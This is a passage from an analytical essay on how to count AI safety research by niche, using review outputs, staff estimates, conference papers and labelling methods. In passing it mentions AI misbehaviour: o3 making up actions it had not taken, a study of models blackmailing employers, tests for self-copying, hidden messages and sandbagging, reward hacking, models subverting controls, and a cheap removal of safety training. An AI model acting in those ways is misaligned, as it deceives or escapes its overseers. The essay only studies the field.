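Readers can't work out the number of organizations in a niche from the number of agendas, because several organizations can share an agenda and one organization can work on several. The entry for AI control names Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, while METR appears under three evaluation agendas. Only a few entries come close to matching a single organization. One is developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms in a model during training and is closely tied to Timaeus.

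The project's *Methodology* page explains how the 2025 edition came together:

1. The authors collected more than 3,000 links. They took every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, everything by about 120 safety researchers, all posts about AI on the forum LessWrong, and several people's link collections.
2. A language model filtered out irrelevant links and suggested an agenda for each of the others.
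3. This step missed some relevant work, so the authors applied a more cautious filter, went through the results by hand and reclassified them.
4. They divided about 70 agendas among themselves, splitting and merging some along the way.
5. Ten friends in the field reviewed a draft of about 80 pages, and the authors then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

The authors also tried having AI derive the categories from the papers, but the results weren't very good.

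The first review had about 200 links, the second about 300 and the third about 800. The authors attributed the latest increase to searching harder and to growth in the field, which they estimated at around 20% a year. At that rate, 200 links would have become only about 290 by 2025. Individual researchers may also be publishing more, but on these figures most of the rise since 2023 probably comes from better searching.

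The earlier editions had loose rules for inclusion. In 2023, an agenda qualified if the author had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. The 2024 authors described their criterion as "vibes". One researcher listed in 2023 was missing from the 2024 edition and was restored only after pointing out the omission. Someone comparing the two lists before the correction could have concluded that the work had stopped.

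The 2024 and 2025 editions use only public information, and the 2025 authors admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that researchers already know how to write a paper about. This favours niches with many ready-made projects, because they will also produce many papers that a survey can find. The 2023 author described mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, as an excellent way into the field, with plenty of prepared projects for newcomers. They also suspected, with low confidence, that it already had enough people.

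### Adding up the 2025 outputs

The 2025 review covers the year to 30 November 2025 and gives the number of outputs for each agenda. It has a separate section for the big AI developers, but much of what that section lists also appears elsewhere. Without the developers' section, the outputs add up as follows:

| Section | Agendas | Outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | 29% |
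| Interpretability ("white-box safety") | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations, including red-teaming | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Multi-agent work | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to solve the problem | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% |
| Total | 74 | 772 | 100% |

(Black-box safety covers ways to shape or monitor a model's behaviour mostly without studying its internals, such as further training and AI control. Multi-agent work concerns groups of AI systems and people, and safety by construction aims at systems whose design gives some assurance that they are safe.)

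Evaluations and interpretability together have 385 outputs, half of the total, but only about a third of the agendas. Adding the 54 outputs in the developers' section to the total would lower the two areas' share of outputs to 47%.

The concentration is clearer among individual agendas. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 57 outputs for red-teaming and 34 for tests of capabilities. In interpretability, it lists 44 for sparse coding, which includes work on sparse autoencoders, and 33 for reverse engineering. These are the review's four largest agendas and account for 22% of its outputs. The next largest, AI control, has 22 outputs.

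Red-teaming makes up almost a third of the evaluations section. Without it, evaluations would have 126 outputs, or 16% of the total, well behind interpretability. The remaining evaluation agendas are mostly small and specific, such as testing whether a model can copy itself to other computers (3 outputs), whether it can hide messages in ordinary text (5) and whether it deliberately underperforms when tested (9).

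### What counts as one output

The website calls all these outputs "papers", but many are blog posts. The list for capability evaluations includes a website with analyses of companies' tests and a forum post arguing that one mathematical curve fits METR's results worse than another. It also includes Open Philanthropy's call for research proposals, and the red-teaming list has a related post about what the funder wanted to support. Each of these counts as much as a benchmark that took a large team months to build.

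Outputs can also appear more than once, because people and works can belong to several agendas. This is sensible for a reference work, since readers can find a paper under any relevant agenda, but it makes the totals less reliable. At least 10 of the 183 evaluation outputs repeat a work from elsewhere in the same section. *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of whether models would blackmail or betray their employers, appears twice under red-teaming and once under evaluations of scheming. Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models, also appears three times, including twice under red-teaming.

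Interpretability also has at least 10 repeats, so removing them would leave the two niches at roughly 173 and 192 outputs. A few works appear in both niches, including a UK AI Security Institute update on using a model's internals to detect deliberate underperformance, which the review lists under two interpretability agendas and one evaluation agenda. Anyone giving each work only one label would have to choose between the niches.

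The language model may also have introduced some errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, noticed that the titles of all three of its listed outputs were invented, although the links led to real work. A listed critique of its approach did not seem to exist. The review now has the correct titles. The invented titles wouldn't have changed the number of outputs, because each was linked to a real work, but they could have misled someone counting topics by searching titles. The authors said that they had written the review themselves and had used language models only for simple tasks under close supervision.

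### Staff estimates by agenda

The review also estimates how many people work on most agendas, which gives a second measure of each niche's size. Adding the low ends and the high ends separately produces these ranges:

| Section | Outputs | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 222 | 811–1,415 |
| Interpretability | 202 | 384–934 |
| Evaluations, including red-teaming | 183 | 361–690 |
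| Theory | 65 | 14–73 |
| Multi-agent work | 62 | 40–65 |
| Using AI to solve the problem | 25 | 20–80 |
| Safety by construction | 13 | 12–115 |

Five agendas have no estimate, and a few others have only a minimum. Capability evaluations and red-teaming are each listed as "100+", which the table counts as 100, so the upper figure for evaluations is too low.

Evaluations and interpretability account for 45% of staff at the low end and 48% at the high end, close to their half of the outputs. But these shares depend heavily on the entry for iterative alignment, where the review estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense", mostly in the teams that refine models at AI companies. If this work is excluded as ordinary product development, the two niches have between 57% and 65% of the staff.

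Even the low estimates are about three times McAleese's count for interpretability (122 people) and more than three times McAleese's count for evaluations (100 people). Some of the difference is real, because the review includes academics and company researchers whom a list of organizations would miss. But adding up agendas also counts some people several times.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), the website's entry for work that applies simple interpretability tools to practical safety problems, estimates 30 to 60 staff and names ten people. The review's catch-all entry for other interpretability work gives the same estimate and the same ten names in the same order. They include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is likely to do interpretability research full time. The two entries add 60 to 120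 people to the total, but they could easily describe a single group of 30 to 60.

Small groups are also hard to measure. The 2024 review estimated the size of one agent foundations group at 1 to 10, and the group's founder replied that the average for the year was 2. The range was correct but too wide to be much use for comparing small niches.

The number of outputs per person also varies widely. Pragmatic interpretability has 3 outputs for 30 to 60 staff, while sparse coding has 44 for 50 to 100. The eight theory agendas with staff estimates have 55 outputs for 14 to 73 people, so some theorists seem to produce several outputs a year each. Many of these outputs are forum posts, which need neither a laboratory nor a large computing budget. Theory therefore looks bigger when measured by outputs than by staff.

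Both niches appear to have grown quickly between 2023 and 2025. The first review estimated that about 63 people worked on capability evaluations and about 112 on interpretability, excluding volunteers and the agendas it could not estimate. The low estimates for 2025 are 261 for evaluations, excluding red-teaming, and 384 for interpretability. By these estimates, evaluations roughly quadrupled and interpretability more than tripled, but the newer edition divides each niche into more agendas, so it is more likely to count the same person twice. The difference between the two growth rates is too small to mean much.

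### Papers at machine-learning conferences

A 2026 study relies less on what its authors happened to know about. It classified all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 through the first two conferences of 2026.

A language model read each paper's title and abstract and classified the paper as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) under AI safety. It then assigned each of these to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale.

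| Subdomain | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Ten other subdomains | 212 | 9% |

Interpretability, red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations together make up 43% of the safety papers. Adversarial robustness (making models withstand hostile inputs) is closely related to red-teaming, and including it would raise the share to 56%.

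These figures pool all the years. About 52% of the safety papers date from 2023 to 2025 and another 43% from 2026, so the shares mostly describe recent research but could differ from those for 2023 to 2025 alone. The mix changed over time. Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities started from almost nothing.

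Safety research as a whole also grew much faster than the conferences did:

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety papers per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 10 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 15 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 42 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 61 |

The number of safety papers grew sevenfold from 2023 to 2025, so a niche's share of them could have halved while its own count more than tripled.

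Interpretability has a similar share in the conference study (28%) and the shallow review (26%), but the two differ on evaluations. At the conferences, red-teaming has five times as many papers as dangerous-capability evaluations. In the shallow review, evaluations other than red-teaming have more than twice as many outputs as red-teaming. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the conference study puts scheming and deception in a separate subdomain, with 34 papers. But where people publish probably matters more. A new method of attacking models suits a conference paper, whereas a report on what one model can do is soon out of date and often goes straight onto the evaluator's website.

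Conference counts can miss much of the work in a niche. AI control has 9 papers in the study's eight years of conferences but 22 outputs in a single year of the shallow review. The study acknowledges that a large part of safety work appears in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, and describes its results as a picture of how safety has entered mainstream AI research.

They also warn that the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is fuzzy. Readers can use the seven-point score to set a stricter threshold for what counts as safety, which might change the shares. The score doesn't measure whether a paper helps to prevent an extreme catastrophe. The authors wanted a score for that, but found that language models were bad at judging it and that human judgements could contradict each other.

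### Who wrote the conference papers

The study also searched the first pages and acknowledgements of the safety papers for the names of known safety organizations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, a credit or a passing mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available text, or 26%, had a confirmed connection.

Which organization publishes most depends on how the study assigns credit. If each paper is credited only to the organization that appeared to lead it, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If every affiliation counts, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The study was more generous in crediting leadership to nonprofits and universities than to companies, which helped Mila in particular. By its own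 estimate, it also missed about 10% of affiliations.

All of these organizations predate 2023. Most of the papers have no connection to any organization on the study's list, so the large number of interpretability papers is weak evidence about what the new organizations do. A new group of three people could publish several papers a year and still add little to a total of 657.

The known organizations' share of safety papers has also fallen. They and the funders on the list were connected to 5 of the 9 papers in 2019, but only 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The organizations publish more every year, but researchers elsewhere have increased their output faster. A directory of safety organizations therefore covers a shrinking share of the published research, even if it lists every new group.

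Funding also links papers to organizations. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, twelve times as many as the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder. Many of the people it supported presumably worked at universities, so their papers would not appear in a list of new organizations.

### How a search term makes a trend

Searching for a phrase is the simplest way to count papers, but it can easily produce a misleading trend. The compiler of the chronology of 323 events searched the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers for terms related to 23 research directions. The first search for interpretability papers included the word "interpretability" on its own, which matched almost all of general machine learning. Researchers have long used that word for explaining any statistical model, including models unrelated to advanced AI.

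The compiler then dropped the bare word and kept narrower terms such as "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" and "probing". The count fell severalfold. The narrower search still shows rapid growth:

| Year | Interpretability papers (narrow search) | All safety papers (combined search) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 |
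| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 |

The second column comes from a single search that combined many safety phrases and counted each paper once. The two searches use different terms, so some interpretability papers may be missing from the combined total, but the ratio between the two counts is still informative. Interpretability papers were equivalent to 20% of the safety total in 2021, 14% in 2023, 12% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of interpretability papers increased more than fivefold, while the ratio rose by only about a fifth. Most of the increase therefore matched the growth of safety research in general, which the first column alone doesn't show.

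The choice of search terms also affected the chronology's comparison of papers with money. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as expected from its grant funding, based on the narrower search. Searching for the bare word would have made the ratio even higher.

Other directions have similar problems. The search for "truthfulness" mostly found ordinary work on factual errors in language models, so the compiler excluded its results from the field's total. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The method had become a standard way of building chatbots, so many of those papers probably have little to do with safety. The compiler also widened several searches during the project, and attributes much of the apparent growth in individual directions to that change.

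A search can also miss work from before a term became popular. "Agent foundations" hardly appears on arXiv before 2024, although people had worked on the subject for more than a decade. Part of any rise in the number of matching papers may therefore come from wider use of the term. The shallow review has a milder version of this problem. Its search for "AI safety" and "AI alignment" would miss a paper that used neither phrase, unless one of the review's other sources led to it. The review also checked everything by 120 safety researchers, which helps, but its authors already knew about those people. The academics Ben described, who work on safety without using the label, are the most likely to be missing.

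### Work that leaves no paper

Published outputs are an especially poor measure of evaluators' work because some test results stay private. If an evaluator tests ten models and publishes reports on two, only those two appear in an output count. The 2023 review explicitly left out secret work, and the 2025 edition warns that relying on public information makes its estimates wrong by an unknown amount.

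Developers' own evaluations are easy to undercount even when the results are public. Arb Research notes that a large amount of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models and can run to 60 pages. A system card may describe dozens of tests, but it would add at most one to a count of outputs, the same as a short forum post about a single test.

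The shallow review's scope also excludes misuse, policy and automated cybersecurity, so it covers only part of what AI security companies do. It leaves out general tests of what AI models can do, although its evaluations section contains some benchmarks that others might describe that way.

Some organizations publish nothing in a given year. The 2025 review lists three that were active but had no public technical safety output known to its authors: Conjecture, Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs. A directory would include all three, and a staff survey would count their employees, but an output count would omit them. It would also omit Safe Superintelligence, which has published little more than a short manifesto.

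## How labels and borrowed lists change the result

Counts by niche depend on how each organization or paper is labeled. In McAleese's table of technical organizations, a few debatable labels cover a large share of the staff. Several of the other counts draw on McAleese's list, or on people who helped with it, so a debatable choice can carry over into them.

### Mixed organizations with a single label

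McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), which McAleese co-wrote nine months earlier, put Anthropic under "Miscellaneous" and called its approach mixed. The review also has an entry for red-teaming, which lists Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team first. The 2025 analysis therefore probably counts some people who do red-teaming as interpretability researchers.

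Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its label doesn't affect the figures for the 30 new organizations, but it does affect the ranking of niches in the whole table. Moving Anthropic to misc would cut interpretability from 122 FTEs to 82 and drop it from second place to fourth, behind misc, evaluations and LLM safety. That would undercount interpretability instead of overcounting it, since Anthropic does employ interpretability researchers.

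The two lists also classify Apollo Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and Palisade Research differently. The 2024 review put all three under "Miscellaneous", a section for groups that were hard to classify or were pursuing many approaches at once. The 2025 table puts Apollo and the institute under evaluations and Palisade under AI security. The labels probably changed because the table needed one for each group, as it is unlikely that all three narrowed their work so much in nine months.

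Six organizations appear in both McAleese's technical and non-technical tables, so the tables have 114 rows but only 108 organizations. The six are the UK institute, Epoch AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety. McAleese gives the UK institute 50 FTEs in the technical table and another 25, under governance, in the non-technical one. The two rows may cover different people, so the staff are not necessarily counted twice, but the rows split one organization between two niches. Counting all 75 as evaluation staff would raise evaluations from 41% to 47% of the new technical staff (125 of 268).

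Red-teaming has no label of its own, so the table doesn't show its share directly. It is split between misc, LLM safety and AI security, and the interpretability figure also includes Anthropic's red team.

FAR.AI has 15 FTEs under misc. According to the 2024 review, its stated aim is a science of robustness, but it also publishes many interpretability papers. Of the four FAR.AI papers the review lists, two are about robustness or corrupted training data and two are about interpretability, including a study of how a neural network plans its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban. The review notes that quite a lot of the most interesting work ended up under "Miscellaneous", and describes this as a sign that something was wrong with its categories.

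The misc label covers only 20 of the 243 FTEs at newer organizations, so it has little effect on their results. But it covers 180 of the 386 FTEs at older organizations, which makes the comparison between the two groups much less certain. Suppose half of the misc staff in both groups actually worked on evaluations, interpretability or AI security. The combined share of those three niches would be 39% instead of 16% at older organizations, and 79% instead of 75% at newer ones. The share at newer organizations would still be higher, but only twice as high instead of nearly five times.

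### Relabelling the new organizations

One way to handle the missing category is a combined label, "evaluations and red-teaming". Besides the three evaluators, four of the 30 new organizations could belong there: Transluce, Gray Swan, Palisade Research and Virtue AI.

Transluce matters most because it has 15 FTEs. At its launch in October 2024, it described itself as a lab building technology for "understanding AI systems". One of its early tools, which displayed the activity of individual neurons inside a model, was clearly interpretability work. A user asked Meta's Llama model how many times the letter r appears in "berry", and it answered zero. The tool showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is also an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer.

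A later appeal for donations gives a broader picture. Transluce listed five kinds of achievement, and only one of them was interpretability. The others were:

- a platform for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, which more than 25 organizations had used
- automated investigators that search for unexpected behaviour in models
- red-teaming, including tests of OpenAI's o3 model, which often made up actions that it had not taken
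- a forum where independent evaluators agree on common standards.

By November 2026, the three headings in the research menu on Transluce's website were incident investigations, evaluations, and training models for oversight. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the lab's work as "research and evaluations". Classifying Transluce under interpretability was reasonable when it launched, but evaluations now fits better.

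Gray Swan offers companies automated attacks on their AI systems, continuous red-teaming and protection for systems in use, according to its *Research-First AI Security*. It also sells independent evaluations to model builders, as Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* explains. More than 23,000 people take part in its red-teaming network, but a staff count includes only those who also work at the company. McAleese's estimate of 3 FTEs is now too low, since the leadership team alone has four people.

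Palisade studies the security of language models and demonstrates what they can do. In one project it removed the safety training from a Llama model for less than $200. The 2024 review's red-teaming entry refers readers to Palisade, which supports reclassifying the organization.

Virtue AI is the least certain of the four. The chronology of 323 events groups it with Palisade and Gray Swan as AI security and evaluation companies, but that description is second-hand.

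Moving all four gives this result:

| Niche | Organizations, McAleese's labels | FTEs, McAleese's labels | Organizations, relabelled | FTEs, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 3 (10%) | 100 (41%) | 7 (23%) | 127 (52%) |
| Interpretability | 7 (23%) | 65 (27%) | 6 (20%) | 50 (21%) |
| AI security | 4 (13%) | 18 (7%) | 1 (3%) | 6 (2%) |
| All others | 16 (53%) | 60 (25%) | 16 (53%) | 60 (25%) |

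Relabeling four organizations more than doubles evaluations' share of organizations and puts evaluations ahead of interpretability. Evaluations' share of staff rises less because three of the four organizations are tiny. Keeping Virtue AI's original label would make little difference, leaving 6 organizations (20%) and 124 FTEs (51%) under the combined label.

The three niches combined still account for 14 of 30 organizations and 183 of 243 FTEs, because every move is from one of these niches to another. The labels of these four groups therefore affect which niche is largest, but not whether the new organizations are concentrated in the three niches as a whole. That depends on groups that could be counted either inside or outside the three, such as the six under LLM safety. If all six turned out to be mainly testing models, the combined share would rise from 47% to 67% of organizations and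 from 75% to 84% of FTEs.

### Allowing several labels

Transluce has to be moved only because each organization gets exactly one label. MATS, which supplied some of McAleese's data, gives its mentors several labels. Its profile *Jacob Steinhardt*, about Transluce's chief executive, lists six areas of focus, including evaluations, robustness and interpretability. Its profile *Neil Chowdhury*, about another Transluce staff member, lists three, including evaluations and interpretability.

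The same approach works for organizations. Transluce would count under both evaluations and interpretability. Apollo would too, because the 2024 review describes an interpretability agenda alongside its evaluations. Gray Swan, Palisade and Virtue AI would keep their AI security label and gain the combined one.

| Niche | Organizations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 7 (23%) | 127 (52%) |
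| Interpretability | 8 (27%) | 84 (35%) |
| AI security | 4 (13%) | 18 (7%) |
| LLM safety | 6 (20%) | 20 (8%) |
| All others | 10 (33%) | 40 (16%) |
| Sum of the rows | 35 (117%) | 289 (119%) |

The totals are still 30 organizations and 243 FTEs, but the rows add up to more than 100% because five organizations appear in two rows each. Each percentage is correct by itself, so 27% of the new organizations do at least some interpretability, but the percentages shouldn't be added together. Evaluations and interpretability together cover 73% of the staff. Adding their percentages (52% and 35%) gives 87% because it counts everyone at Apollo and Transluce twice.

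The staff column also counts all 19 of Apollo's FTEs under interpretability, even if only a few of them worked on it. Dividing each mixed organization's staff equally between its two niches brings the total back to 243, with 43% in evaluations and red-teaming and 28% in interpretability, almost the same as McAleese's 41% and 27%. The match is partly luck, because the equal split is a guess and only the organizations know how many people work in each team.

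### When a label goes out of date

In November 2026, OpenAI chose four outside groups to assess its models from inside the company: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. McAleese had put Apollo and METR under evaluations, and Goodfire and Transluce under interpretability. Goodfire and Transluce have different jobs at OpenAI, so their selection alone doesn't justify moving both to evaluations in a directory.

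Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect problems such as deception and reward hacking (getting a reward by cheating instead of doing the task). This is plainly evaluation work. Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to examine models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs, according to OpenAI's description quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

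Goodfire's role at OpenAI is assessment, but its method is still interpretability. Its own research is also hard to label. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and describes using probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, to catch it as it happens. The paper fits under interpretability by method and monitoring by purpose.

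A list therefore needs a rule on whether labels describe methods or purposes. If Goodfire's 29 FTEs were counted in the relabelled evaluations group because of their purpose, that group would have 64% of the new staff and interpretability 9%. Sorting by method leaves the shares at 52% and 21%.

Apollo has changed too, and the interpretability label, which was right in 2024, may no longer apply. In November 2026, its website had sections on science, monitoring and governance, and offered a product called Watcher. Evaluations are still a large part of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

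A count of organizations founded from 2023 to 2025 should use labels from a single stated date. The multi-label figures above instead combine a 2024 description of Apollo with later descriptions of Transluce and Gray Swan. Mixing dates can create a false shift between niches or hide a real one.

Renaming an organization can also change the count. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name that year. A search for "safety" in organizations' names would find both institutes in 2024 and neither in 2026.

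### New categories in the yearly reviews

The shallow reviews change both their categories and what they put in them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put both evaluations and interpretability in a section called "Understand existing models". The evaluations part had three entries: general tests of capabilities and safety, red-teaming, and the search for strange behaviour in models.

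According to *Methodology*, the 2025 edition replaced the main division between controlling and understanding models with one between black-box and white-box work. It also gave evaluations their own section because the niche had become "so massive". That section has 12 agendas, so anyone comparing entry counts would conclude that evaluations had quadrupled in a year.

Much of this increase comes from splitting old entries. In 2024, the general evaluations entry listed outputs that included a test of whether models understand their own situation and a paper on deliberate underperformance. In 2025, each of these subjects had its own agenda. Work on hidden messages, listed under red-teaming in 2024, also got its own agenda in 2025.

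Some work moved out of evaluations, such as research on the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A. This research was classed under evaluations in 2024 and under black-box safety in 2025, in an agenda called "model psychopathology" with 9 outputs.

The 2025 edition also has no "Miscellaneous" section. In 2024, that section included the UK institute, with its testing software and pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Under the 2025 system, the same kind of work would count as evaluations, which would make that niche look bigger even if evaluators' output had not changed.

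The 2025 list cautions that its categories are specific to that year and describes its new agendas as less "charisma-based" and more about the type of solution. Some 2024 entries, such as Simplex and Timaeus, corresponded closely to a single group. The newer agendas do so less often, which makes it even harder to convert agendas into organizations.

A fair comparison would re-sort both years' outputs under one set of categories. The 2024 review has only about 300 links, so this would be tedious but feasible. Without it, readers can't tell from the totals whether a section's share changed because of researchers' choices or because the review was reorganized.

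### Lists that share sources

Several of the counts are related:

- McAleese used data on organizations from Ryan Kidd of MATS for the 2025 tables.
- McAleese was also a co-author of the 2024 shallow review.
- The 2025 shallow review started from the 2024 review's list of agendas.
- The chronology took its new organizations from McAleese's tables and its research milestones for 2024 and 2025 from the shallow review.
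- MATS commissioned the 2026 census.

The chronology's borrowing from McAleese is easy to see. The six interpretability groups in its 2024 wave are the same six that McAleese dates to 2024. Some unusual labels also match, with both lists placing Softmax under multi-agent alignment and Formation Research under lock-in risk, the danger that harmful values or institutions become permanent. McAleese's two tables have 26 rows with a founding year of 2024, and the chronology has 24 foundings for that year.

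Both sources report that six interpretability groups opened in 2024, but their agreement adds little evidence, because if McAleese had missed a seventh group, the chronology would probably have missed it too. The chronology's compiler linked each event to a primary source, such as a company's website. These links help confirm the entries but can't reveal groups missing from the list.

Independent lists would be much more informative, because their overlap can be used to estimate how many organizations both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see what fraction of a second catch has marks. If the first list has *a* organizations, the second has *b*, and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is:

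*a* × *b* ÷ *m*

Suppose one list has 60 organizations, another has 50, and they share 30. The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100, which would imply that the first list missed 40 and the second missed 50. If the second compiler had copied most entries from the first list, the two might share 48 instead. The estimate would then be 62.5, and the first list would look almost complete. Copying increases the overlap without finding new organizations, so it makes the estimate too low, and the error grows as more entries are copied.

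Catalyze Impact's cohort offers a rough independent check on McAleese's tables, because an incubator knows its own participants without consulting a directory. Of the 11 organizations Catalyze presented from its 2024/25 pilot, only Luthien appears in the tables. This suggests that the tables cover very small new groups poorly, though it doesn't prove that McAleese missed ten active organizations, because some may never have found funding and one was still secret. Most of the cohort was working outside evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability.

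### Errors from machine labelling

Several of the counts used language models. McAleese told a reader that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* used Gemini to help find organizations but not to produce the staff figures. The main risk of using Gemini is therefore that the count misses an organization.

The 2025 shallow review relied on a language model for more steps, and some of the model's errors reached the finished publication, including invented titles for AE Studio's work. The web address for a supposed critique of AE Studio's approach contained the words "example-critique", which looks like a placeholder that a model had filled in. The commenter who noticed could not tell how many other sections had the same problem.

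Wrongly rejected papers are a more serious problem for a count than invented titles. The authors reclassified by hand only the links that had passed a cautious automated filter, so they missed any relevant paper the filter rejected unless it turned up some other way.

All 3,300 or so candidate links are public, so other people can measure the remaining error. The review excluded roughly 2,500 of them. If someone read a random 200 of the excluded links and found that 8 should have been included, that 4% rate would imply about 100 missing outputs. If most of the 8 were about red-teaming, the review would also be understating that niche's share.

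People make mistakes too. A reader found the Center for AI Safety listed twice in the 2024 review's spreadsheet, once under its full name and once as "CAIS". But different people tend to make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out. A model that tends to confuse red-teaming with robustness may do so in every paper it labels, and a larger sample does not correct that error. This is a concern for the conference study, in which a model assigned all 2,328 safety papers to subdomains.

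### Checking labels with two independent coders

Social scientists often test a classification by having two people, called coders, apply it separately. For the new AI safety organizations, this would involve several steps:

1. Write down a definition of each niche and rules for difficult cases, such as whether labels describe methods or purposes.
2. Save the same evidence for each organization from the same date, such as its description of itself, its staff page and its recent publications.
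3. Have two people label every organization without seeing each other's answers or any existing labels.
4. Measure how often they agree, then have them discuss the disagreements or ask a third person to decide.
5. Publish both original sets of labels along with the final one.

None of the counts of organizations described here went through this process. The 2025 shallow review had expert reviewers, who can catch obvious mistakes, but they see the existing label first and may accept one they would not have chosen.

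Simple percentage agreement makes coders look better than they are, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. As an illustration, McAleese's labels and the relabelled version can be treated as the work of two coders using five categories: evaluations, interpretability, AI security, LLM safety and all others. They agree on 26 of the 30 organizations, or 87%. Given how often each coder uses each label, they would agree on about 23% by chance, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.23) ÷ (1 − 0.23), or about 0.83.

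Most researchers would consider 0.83 a very good result. Yet one coder puts 10% of the organizations under evaluations and the other puts 23% there. Of the seven organizations that either coder calls evaluators, they agree on only three. A high overall score can hide serious disagreement about a small niche, so the coders should report agreement for each niche separately. (The 0.83 is also too flattering, because the relabelling started from McAleese's labels and reconsidered only a few of them.)

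If organizations can have several labels, coders answer a yes-or-no question for each niche, such as whether the organization does any interpretability research. They could also estimate the fraction of its staff in each niche. This would be more useful than dividing the organization equally among its niches, but much harder to do from public information.

Anyone short of time could start with the five largest new organizations. They have 59% of the new staff, so checking them would resolve most of the uncertainty about each niche's share of staff. The coders would need to check all 30 to resolve the uncertainty about each niche's share of organizations.
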